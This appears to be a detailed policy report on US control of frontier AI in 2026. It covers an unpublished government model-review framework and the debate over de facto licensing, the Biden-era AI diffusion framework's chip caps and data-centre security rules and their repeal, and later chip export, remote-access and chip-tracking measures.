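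The administration finished the framework around the 1 August deadline and discussed it with technology companies three days later, but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that the framework was complete, but the official it cited gave no details of its contents. The White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

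Three people familiar with the framework told POLITICO that it exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The reported exemption, which matters a great deal for security, would leave the framework focused on the most capable products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

There is a practical case for the exemption. The US government cannot make a Chinese company submit its weights for review, and a burden that fell only on American open-weight developers might help their Chinese competitors. At the time, open models were also less capable than the best closed ones.

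But a review before release is most useful for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was roughly as capable as Mythos 5. If reports of the exemption are right, it excludes from review models with the same kind of abilities that led the government to intervene in June. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, argue more generally that US export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

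In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had shown it only to selected companies and had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The selected companies could prepare for the review, while their excluded competitors had not seen its rules. An exemption for open weights would reduce this disadvantage but would not help a small company that keeps its weights private.

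The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it for Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner lists basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may share a model with other governments. The government's role had already extended beyond new releases to jointly reviewing applicants for Anthropic's highest cyber tier.

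### Is this licensing?

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The authority that grants it decides on each applicant or activity, can usually attach conditions or take the permission away, and can punish those who act without it. The June directive, the GPT-5.6 preview and the executive order meet this description to different degrees:

| Element of a licence | Directive on Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 preview | Framework, as described in the order |
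|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ban on acting without permission | Yes, for use by foreign nationals | None known | No |
| Government decides on each case | Yes, through the annex | Yes, for each early customer | It helps to choose partners |
| Conditions attached | Yes | Further testing before wider release | Not stated |
| Power to withdraw permission | Yes | None stated | None stated |
| Legal penalty | Yes, under export law | None known | None |

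The directive was a licence requirement, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June used that term. It covered the export of two models, not the release of models in general, but it worked as a ban on release because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. Whether Commerce had the power to impose it is a separate question.

Under the order, a developer can decline to take part and still release its model, so the framework is not licensing, at least on paper. The order sets no penalty for declining, though the unpublished version of the framework might add pressure or incentives.

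The GPT-5.6 preview is the hardest case. The government approved customers one by one, as a licensing office might, but no known law required OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of an export ban made up for the missing law:

1. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers.
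2. It had just forced a rival to withdraw two models.
3. OpenAI had reason to expect similar treatment if it refused.
4. A request that a company cannot safely refuse works like a legal requirement.
5. So OpenAI effectively needed permission to release the model.

OpenAI's announcement supports premise 1, and premise 2 is a matter of record. Premise 3 is harder to prove, since OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened it. But the administration's own account of the Anthropic dispute is strong evidence for the premise. According to Sacks, officials made a request, Anthropic refused, and the export controls followed. OpenAI would have had good reason to take that into account.

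OpenAI also said it agreed because a short preview offered "the strongest path to broader availability". A company that believed it could release the model to everyone that day would be unlikely to describe a restricted preview as the best route to a wide release. But OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the government, so fear of export controls may not have been its only motive.

The claim of de facto licensing is therefore well supported for the GPT-5.6 preview. It is weaker for what has happened since, because the framework is secret and outsiders cannot tell whether a developer could refuse a request without consequences. If a developer openly declined a review, released its model and suffered no retaliation, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary.

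People with very different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order the start of "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, described an "informal" system with no consistent rules, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at Wharton, described a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing powers.

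### Control without published rules

Licensing could be justified. The United States licenses power plants and drugs, and a government may know things about foreign hackers that an AI company does not. The administration mainly argues that models with strong cyber skills could help criminals or hostile states, including Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies. CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

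Some critics accept part of this case. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but objects that one president can control such powerful products in secret, without clear authority from Congress.

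Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that counts its own party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the opposing party's, or that holds back one company's model while a competitor with better political connections goes ahead. No public evidence shows that the government chose partners for such reasons. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. Without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the government could easily show whether the dispute had affected the decision.

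Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its entire benchmark, a developer could train a model to do badly on it, and an adversary might learn which attacks most worry American officials. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that this doesn't justify hiding everything. Encryption export rules long set public limits on key length while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The government could likewise publish the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review without revealing the tests.

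De Mooy also wants a deadline after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Developers would receive written reasons and could appeal. These rules would have helped Anthropic in June, when it received a letter that did not explain what it had to fix. They would also make mistaken decisions easier to correct, because another official could compare the evidence with a stated standard.

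Organisations that want early access need published criteria as well. A hospital cannot tell from the two lists of 26 June whether it was left out because its security was weak, because it applied too late or because nobody had thought of it. If the government required, say, phishing-resistant logins and an outside audit, the hospital could meet those conditions and apply again. The government's lists are closer to identity conditions, since they name who may use a model and, as far as the public knows, do not depend on how well those users protect it.

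Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States also lacks a trusted, standard way to evaluate a model's risks, as well as proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. In June, Commerce could have limited both models to approved organisations from the start, as it did with Mythos 5 two weeks later. That would still have interrupted service for the public, but many defenders could have kept working.

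### What the EU has put in writing

The EU's AI Act publicly sets out when the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model. The office can do so to check whether a developer follows the law, if the developer's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate serious risks from the most capable models. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline for the request.

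The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's highest court can review those fines. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a day after the deadline for the American framework.

Developers can also predict fairly well whether the strictest rules apply to them. The Act presumes they do if a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which a developer can estimate before training begins. De Mooy cautions that such a threshold is only a screen, since later training can make a model more dangerous without adding much to the total. The American benchmark is a better guide to danger because it tests what a model can do, but its threshold is secret.

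The EU's powers are compulsory, while the American framework is officially voluntary. But developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model in Europe, and the office has no role in choosing their first customers. It might therefore begin an evaluation only after a dangerous model is in wide use. An American review before launch has a better chance of finding a flaw in time to fix it.

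## The US AI diffusion framework: chips and weights in exchange for secure data centres

The US government had published conditions for access once before, for chips and weights rather than hosted models. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion framework. The framework required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any other country, but relaxed this requirement for countries the administration trusted and for data centres that met security conditions.

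The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, published the official text as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Its main worries were that Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips, and that anyone who stole a set of weights could instantly send copies around the world. But the bureau also wanted American companies to be able to build data centres abroad and foreign companies to benefit from AI.

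The framework placed no new restrictions on apps and programming interfaces, so people abroad could keep using American models through them. By contrast, the June 2026 directive against Anthropic restricted who could use two hosted models.

### Three groups of countries

Earlier US rules aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from China and other countries of concern. The framework extended the licence requirement to the whole world because the bureau now also wanted to control where companies built the large clusters of chips that train frontier models. It divided countries into three groups:

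| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Controlled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand | No licence needed if the buyer signs a certificate about how it will use them | No licence needed for companies from this group |
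| Middle | Most other countries | Small orders without a licence; larger ones by licence up to a national cap, or through approved data centres | Licence normally refused, unless the recipient is a company from the trusted group |
| Restricted | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

A country joined the trusted group if its government had measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and if its companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. The group left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal.

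For chips, the trusted group's privileges did not depend on how secure the buyer's data centre was. A German buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, use them for prohibited purposes or rent such companies enough computing power to train a controlled model. It did not have to meet the data-centre security requirements. A Polish competitor with better security would still have needed a licence or special approval for a large order. The bureau relied on the German government to enforce export controls, which may prevent smuggling but does little to stop a spy from breaking into a badly protected data centre.

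The buyer's ultimate parent company also had to come from the trusted group, so a Polish company could not avoid the rules by opening a subsidiary in Berlin.

### The caps, in H100s

The framework measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The licence requirement covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some less powerful chips with high performance for their area.

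Dividing the framework's limits by the H100's TPP gives these numbers of chips:

| Limit for middle-group countries | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap after the largest possible increase | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
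| The same company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The approved company's figures are totals installed by each date rather than new chips each quarter. Chips no longer counted towards the limits once they broke or their owner sold or moved them. A newer chip with twice the H100's TPP would have counted twice as much towards a limit.

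The bureau could up to double a country's chip cap if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. Company approval was worth much more to a large builder, because by 2027 a single approved company could have had more than six times as many chips as the ordinary national cap allowed.

### Universal and national approval

A validated end user (VEU) is a data-centre operator that Commerce has approved in advance to receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. Commerce had opened the VEU programme to data centres in October 2024, and the framework split it into two forms.

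Only companies from the trusted group could become universal VEUs. A single approval allowed them to build data centres in every country outside the restricted group. They had to keep at least 75% of their advanced computing power in trusted countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

An American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have installed the equivalent of up to 250,000 of them in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have had to build in at least four to reach the limit. It could have installed more chips in Poland than the country's cap, because chips belonging to approved companies did not count towards it.

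National VEUs could come from any country outside the restricted group. They got a separate allocation for each country where they were approved, and several could operate in the same country. The bureau set these allocations to stay about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

The limits on location had a different purpose from the security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, as saying that the rule kept "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries. A data centre in the middle group could reach its limit however secure it was.

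### What an approved data centre had to secure

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the main requirements for approved data centres. To protect chips and data, the centres had to comply with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest cloud standard. They also needed cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and controls on their ownership, staff and supply chains. According to Gibson Dunn's guide to the rule, they had to meet physical security requirements as well.

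FedRAMP High itself covers much of this. Its controls require an operator to check who enters the building, keep visitor records, screen staff before giving them access, end that access when they leave, and check for counterfeit components. This is a sensible baseline for protecting expensive chips, because a thief who cannot enter the building or bribe an insider has few ways to remove them.

The ownership requirement addressed the risk that a data centre could meet every FedRAMP control and secretly belong to a Chinese company. Applicants also had to disclose their business and corporate ties, including direct sales, to governments and military organisations in the restricted countries. The framework combined these identity conditions with security conditions in one application.

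One company may own a data centre's chips, another operate them and a third guard the building. The owner of the chips had to apply for approval, and if another company operated them, that company needed approval too. The owner also had to name any other companies whose work affected compliance, and the government could ask those companies for written assurances. Without these rules, an approved owner could have handed the building's security to a contractor that nobody had checked.

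Universal VEUs had to notify the bureau 180 days before any chips went to a new data centre. The bureau would add the site to a public list so that sellers could see where they were allowed to ship. The owner could list a corporate address instead of the site's location, so the list would not show thieves exactly where the chips were.

Most of the framework's requirements had a compliance date of 15 May 2025. But the bureau gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the data-centre guidelines, which contained the security conditions for storing controlled weights.

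The Bureau of Industry and Security described the measures as "concrete, verifiable, and robust". Applicants had to certify that they would follow the guidelines, and several government agencies would review the application, which is a stronger check than certification alone. But a company that certifies its future conduct is only stating what it intends to do, so the measures' value would have depended on how well officials checked the data centre after the chips arrived.

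### A Polish company orders 20,000 chips

For example, a Polish data-centre company that wanted 20,000 H100s in 2025 to rent to European businesses could have bought about 1,700 a year under the small-order exception, with no data-centre security requirements. Getting all 20,000 would have taken almost 12 years. The company would have had to buy directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that its orders from all sellers stayed within the annual limit. The exporter would have had to send that certificate to the bureau within 30 days of shipping and report any shipment of more than about 200 chips.

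A licence would have been faster. The application had to include a firm purchase order, which stopped companies from reserving part of the national cap for chips they might never buy. The bureau would normally have approved the licence as long as Poland stayed within its cap of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. If other Polish buyers had already received licences for 35,000, only 15,000 would have been left. The bureau's policy was to refuse further applications once the cap was full.

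The third route was to become a national VEU. The company could have installed up to 100,000 H100s in Poland by the end of 2025, regardless of how many other Polish companies had bought. In return, it would have had to meet FedRAMP High and the other requirements, and let the US government review its ownership and foreign business ties. If it had later expanded into the Czech Republic, approval for that country would have given it a second allocation.

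The Polish company could not have become a universal VEU because it was not from a trusted country. An American competitor could have become one, and could then have built a data centre in Warsaw under the same approval it used everywhere else. The Polish company's customers might have rented secure computing power from that competitor instead, leaving the Polish company with less business.

### The control on weights

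The framework would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025). It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including later training such as fine-tuning but not data collection. The bureau called training computation a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures. The bureau did not control smaller models because companies already stored the weights of these models around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

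If training used 40% of the chips' maximum speed, 50,000 H100s would have reached 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The 1,700 chips from one year's small orders would have needed almost five years. A middle-group country could therefore have trained a model above the threshold within its national cap if one company had got most of the chips. The cap was meant to keep such countries behind the frontier, which the bureau expected to move well past 10²⁶.

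The bureau was stricter about weights than about chips because one theft could do permanent damage. It would normally have refused a licence to send controlled weights to a company from the middle group, even one with excellent security.

A company from the trusted group could store controlled model weights in a middle-group country without a licence if the exporter first ensured that the recipient had the security measures in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. An American cloud company could therefore have stored the weights in its own secure data centre in Warsaw without a licence, but a Polish company there would have needed one to receive them.

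The control also applied to weights that foreign developers produced with chips made using American technology. Otherwise, a developer could have avoided it by training outside the United States. Companies from trusted countries did not need a licence to let their foreign employees work with the weights, which made the framework more lenient on this point than the June 2026 directive.

Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, because a thief could download a better model instead. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Developers could also fine-tune an open model without making it subject to the control, as long as the extra training used less than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best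 open model, whichever was higher.

Under this exemption, the control would automatically cover fewer closed models as open models improved. By November 2026, when anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the exemption might have lifted the control on many closed models that the framework's drafters had considered dangerous.

### Can scarce chips buy better security?

The bureau wanted the caps to encourage companies to seek approval. Its case for trading chips for security runs as follows:

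1. Companies in the middle group want more advanced chips than the small-order exception and national caps allow.
2. They cannot get comparable chips without American permission.
3. The extra chips are worth more to them than the cost of meeting the requirements.
4. The requirements make it harder to divert chips or steal weights.
5. So offering more chips to approved companies makes chips and weights abroad safer.

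The first premise is plausible for companies that planned very large clusters but false for many others. A university that needed 500 H100s could have used the small-order exception every year without ever considering FedRAMP High. This flaw is minor because the largest clusters pose the greatest risk if the wrong people gain control of them.

The chip industry mainly disputed the second premise. Nvidia and other companies opposed the framework as soon as the government announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Chip designers and cloud platforms lobbied against it for months. They warned that tight limits would push customers towards Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*, which cites The Register. The United States would then lose both the sales and its influence over how those customers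 protected their data centres.

These companies had an interest in selling more chips. The objection also depends on whether Chinese suppliers could have delivered enough good chips, and a warning from their competitors is weak evidence that they could. But the Trump administration took the competition seriously. When it withdrew the framework, the Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. Such a ban might support the second premise by making Chinese chips riskier to buy, if foreign companies believed the United States would enforce it.

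American cloud companies had another reason to object, because even if they met every security requirement, they would still have to keep three quarters of their computing power in trusted countries. Once a company reached its limit, the offer of more chips no longer gave it a reason to improve security. The bureau could reply that even a well-protected data centre carried some risk, so it made sense to limit how much computing power any one foreign country held.

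For governments, the third premise involved diplomacy as well as the cost of guards and logins. The framework publicly ranked Poland as a greater risk than Germany, its neighbour and ally, and gave a US agency power over how many chips Polish companies could buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that US partners, allies and industry protested. The Trump administration also argued that the framework would have harmed diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe.

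A Polish company might have wanted the chips enough to accept the offer, even though its government protested against the country's ranking. But enforcement abroad would have been harder without governments' help, and officials who feel insulted by a rule have less reason to help investigate a missing shipment. The possible increase in the cap was meant to win that help, but governments had to negotiate for it, while countries in the trusted group did not need an increase.

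The fourth premise has a more practical weakness. A smuggler would probably have avoided the approved data centres and used the small-order exception. Ten buyers using their full allowance for three years could have obtained about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than one country's cap. These chips would not have counted towards the cap, and the buyers would not have needed a secure data centre. The exception did ban distributors and require certificates, but a front company would readily have signed one. The bureau might have caught such a company through reports of larger shipments if it had enough staff to follow them up.

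Security controls also do not stop a company from renting chips to the wrong customer. A Chinese company can train its model from abroad on chips that stay in a secure data centre. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The framework's certificate for buyers in trusted countries was meant to close part of this gap by barring those buyers from renting out enough computing power for outsiders to train a controlled model.

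TechRound reports that a few "security voices" supported the bargain. The argument for it is fairly convincing for large approved data centres, which would have had strong reasons to protect their chips and their approval, but much weaker for small buyers. Nobody knows whether enough large companies would have accepted the terms, because Commerce ended the framework before most of them had to decide.

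### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the framework. It had received 67 public comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's official record (2025). The bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

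A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the framework stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce promised to publish a formal repeal but did not do so for a year and a half. During that time, the officials responsible for enforcing the framework had orders not to.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May, concluded that the framework remained legally in effect. Commerce had explained that it was only beginning to repeal the framework, and GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet a final action.

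GAO concluded, however, that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the framework was a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that it was merely using its discretion over which violations to pursue. But agencies usually do that by setting priorities, and Commerce had set the whole framework aside for everyone. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the bureau had not submitted the rule or indicated whether it would.

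The framework's text still required exporters to get a licence, but Commerce had promised not to punish them for exporting without one. GAO's decision did not force Commerce to start enforcing the framework.

The weight control was still in the regulations when Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but the department relied on other provisions. This is understandable, since the weight control did not cover ordinary use of a hosted model and Commerce had publicly disowned it.

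Commerce formally repealed most of the framework on 19 November 2026, including the weight control and several licence exceptions, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept two parts. One is an exception that lets companies send chips abroad for development, manufacturing or storage, as long as the chips do not go to restricted countries and are not used to train AI. The other is the worldwide reach of US rules over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Neither part sets security standards for data centres.

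The framework's history therefore looks different in law and in practice:

| Date | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The framework took effect | Companies could use some exceptions and apply for approval, but did not yet have to comply |
| 15 May 2025 | Most requirements began to apply | Commerce did not enforce them |
| 15 January 2026 | The security conditions for storing weights began to apply | Commerce did not enforce them |
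| 19 November 2026 | Commerce repealed most of the framework | The manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach over chips remained |

The government had also prepared for the two new kinds of approval. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to exporters, announced codes for reporting shipments to universal and national VEUs. The codes are not evidence that any such shipments took place.

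## Chip exports since the framework was withdrawn: conditions set deal by deal

When the Commerce Department dropped the AI diffusion framework in May 2025, it promised a simpler replacement. It has not adopted a rule that offers data centres worldwide more chips for meeting a published security standard. By December 2026, a buyer's terms depended on its location, its ownership, who rented its chips and, for some buyers, what they had negotiated with the US government.

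The nearest thing to a general rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which repealed most of the framework on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the public comments on it until 19 January 2027. Together with older rules, it leaves this position:

| Where the chips go | Licence needed? | Terms |
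|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Yes | Case-by-case review for chips like Nvidia's H200, on set conditions; normally refused for stronger chips |
| Companies elsewhere with a Chinese parent | Yes | Normally refused |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer or its parent is based in the United States and the exporter files reports | Set in the licence |
| Other countries under older licence rules, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Yes | Set in the licence |
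| Any data centre that rents a lot of computing power to companies from China or other restricted countries | Yes | Case-by-case review |
| Most other countries, including Poland | No, unless an earlier row applies | No data-centre security standard |

The Polish company that wanted 20,000 H100s could now buy them without a licence, as long as it did not rent too many to a Chinese customer. It would not have to meet FedRAMP High. The general rules now focus much more on who uses the chips than on how well they are secured.

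The framework had restated some older guidance, and Morrison Foerster writes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied after Commerce withdrew the framework. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences before then, though Trump administration officials dispute that there was ever a loophole.

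### The Gulf approvals and the export programme

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the announcement did not list. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether G42 must meet FedRAMP High, keep certain customers off the chips or only send Washington a regular report.

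The commercial terms of these deals are easier for outsiders to check than the security terms. When the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI in May 2025, the White House announced that the UAE would invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion of the technology. The public can see whether the American data centres get built, but has no way to check daily security at a site in Abu Dhabi, such as whether guards inspect badges.

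President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to sell complete AI systems abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, applications and security measures, and the government can support the sale. Every package must comply with existing export controls, so companies in the programme still need any required export licences. The order requires packages to include security measures but does not specify how strong they must be.

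### H200s for China

The most detailed published conditions apply to sales to China. The bureau used to refuse nearly all licences for such chips. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) changed this in January for chips below set performance limits, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. To have an application considered case by case, the exporter has to satisfy these conditions:

| Subject | Condition |
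|---|---|
| American supply | Exports must not delay US orders, and the computing power sent to China may be at most half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States, for the same product |
| Performance | An independent US laboratory tests a sample of the chips before export |
| Users | No military or intelligence users; the buyer describes how it checks its customers |
| Cloud customers | The exporter lists intended customers from China and seven other places |
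| Trained models | Cloud providers and their customers must not pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission |
| Physical security | The exporter describes the buyer's arrangements |

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

The rule's summary says the buyer must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the detailed terms require only a description of its physical security. A buyer whose data centre had one guard and a fence could describe them accurately, and officials would have to decide whether they were enough. The lack of a standard makes some sense, because the United States has little reason to protect a Chinese company's models from theft. It wants to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, and physical security doesn't help if the buyer gives the military access.

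The condition on weights is more ambitious. Read literally, it would stop a Chinese company that rents H200s from publishing an open-weight model trained on them, because anyone could then download the weights. This would be hard to enforce, since a company could claim it had trained the model on other chips.

Much of the evidence is second-hand, because the exporter passes on what the Chinese buyer tells it. The bureau promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications. The laboratory is independent, but it tests the chips before they leave the United States, so its tests can't show whether the buyer later misuses them.

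The rule also treats a company's offices differently depending on where they are. A Chinese company can get a case-by-case review if it applies for H200s for use in Shanghai, but an application for its Singapore subsidiary would normally fail.

### Checking who rents the chips

An exporter can vet a data centre thoroughly and still not know who will use its chips. For years this hardly mattered legally, because the bureau held that its export rules did not cover cloud computing.

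The November rule narrows that position. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from China or another restricted country. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, that many H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the diffusion framework began to control model weights, so the threshold covers projects much smaller than frontier training.

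To comply, a data centre has to identify each customer, trace the customer's owners up to the ultimate parent and add up the computing power it supplies. The total has to include computing power from other sites that are linked to share work. Suppose two linked sites in Malaysia rent 500 and 400 H100s to the same Chinese company. Their combined total exceeds the threshold, although neither site does alone.

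The company could instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 7,000, without any provider exceeding the threshold. Training one large model across ten separate clouds would be hard, but running many copies of an existing model would not.

A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips are delivered also needs a licence, and one that already had such customers has until 17 February 2027 to get it. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, which gives customers a reason to describe other work as recommendations. A provider that does not inspect its customers' programs may find it hard to tell the difference.

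Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption for US-headquartered companies in the five diversion-risk countries depends on monthly reports. Commerce can also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

### Chips that report their location

Customer checks do not show whether the chips are still in the building. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to verify that they are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options reported by MIT Technology Review: inspections, company statements and signals from the chip itself.

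A location signal can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server cannot exceed

distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

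A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network might have caused it. The method also fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to another machine near the server. Location checks cannot replace customer checks, because a chip that stays in Kuala Lumpur passes the test even if a Chinese military laboratory is renting it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Foster wants the bill passed and Nvidia would have to pay for the tracking. If Foster's account is accurate, the staff's statement would carry some weight because it went against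 Nvidia's interest.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department would choose the method, and inspections would only have to be "periodic". Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a smuggler warned of a visit could hide violations beforehand. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable".

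The Chip Security Act may soon become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The site cites a Bloomberg report that Congress is on track to pass the controls within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text goes to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

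The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, is not among those three bills. Cloud checks therefore depend on the November rule, which a later administration could repeal.

### The evidence on smuggling

Prosecutions are better evidence of smugglers' methods than of how many chips get through. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors accused others in the same investigation of replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

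In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over servers worth about $2.5 billion that an American manufacturer had sold to a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the defendants sent many of the servers on to China and set up dummies to fool inspectors. If true, the allegation supports Rehman's worry about announced inspections. A dummy would pass an audit that only counts boxes, but it could not respond to a signed location request.

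The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It based the estimate on press reports and other public signs of smuggling. The range is so wide that smuggling could have been a minor problem or a large part of China's supply. The median is almost three times the number of H100s that the diffusion framework would have allowed an ordinary middle-group country over three years.

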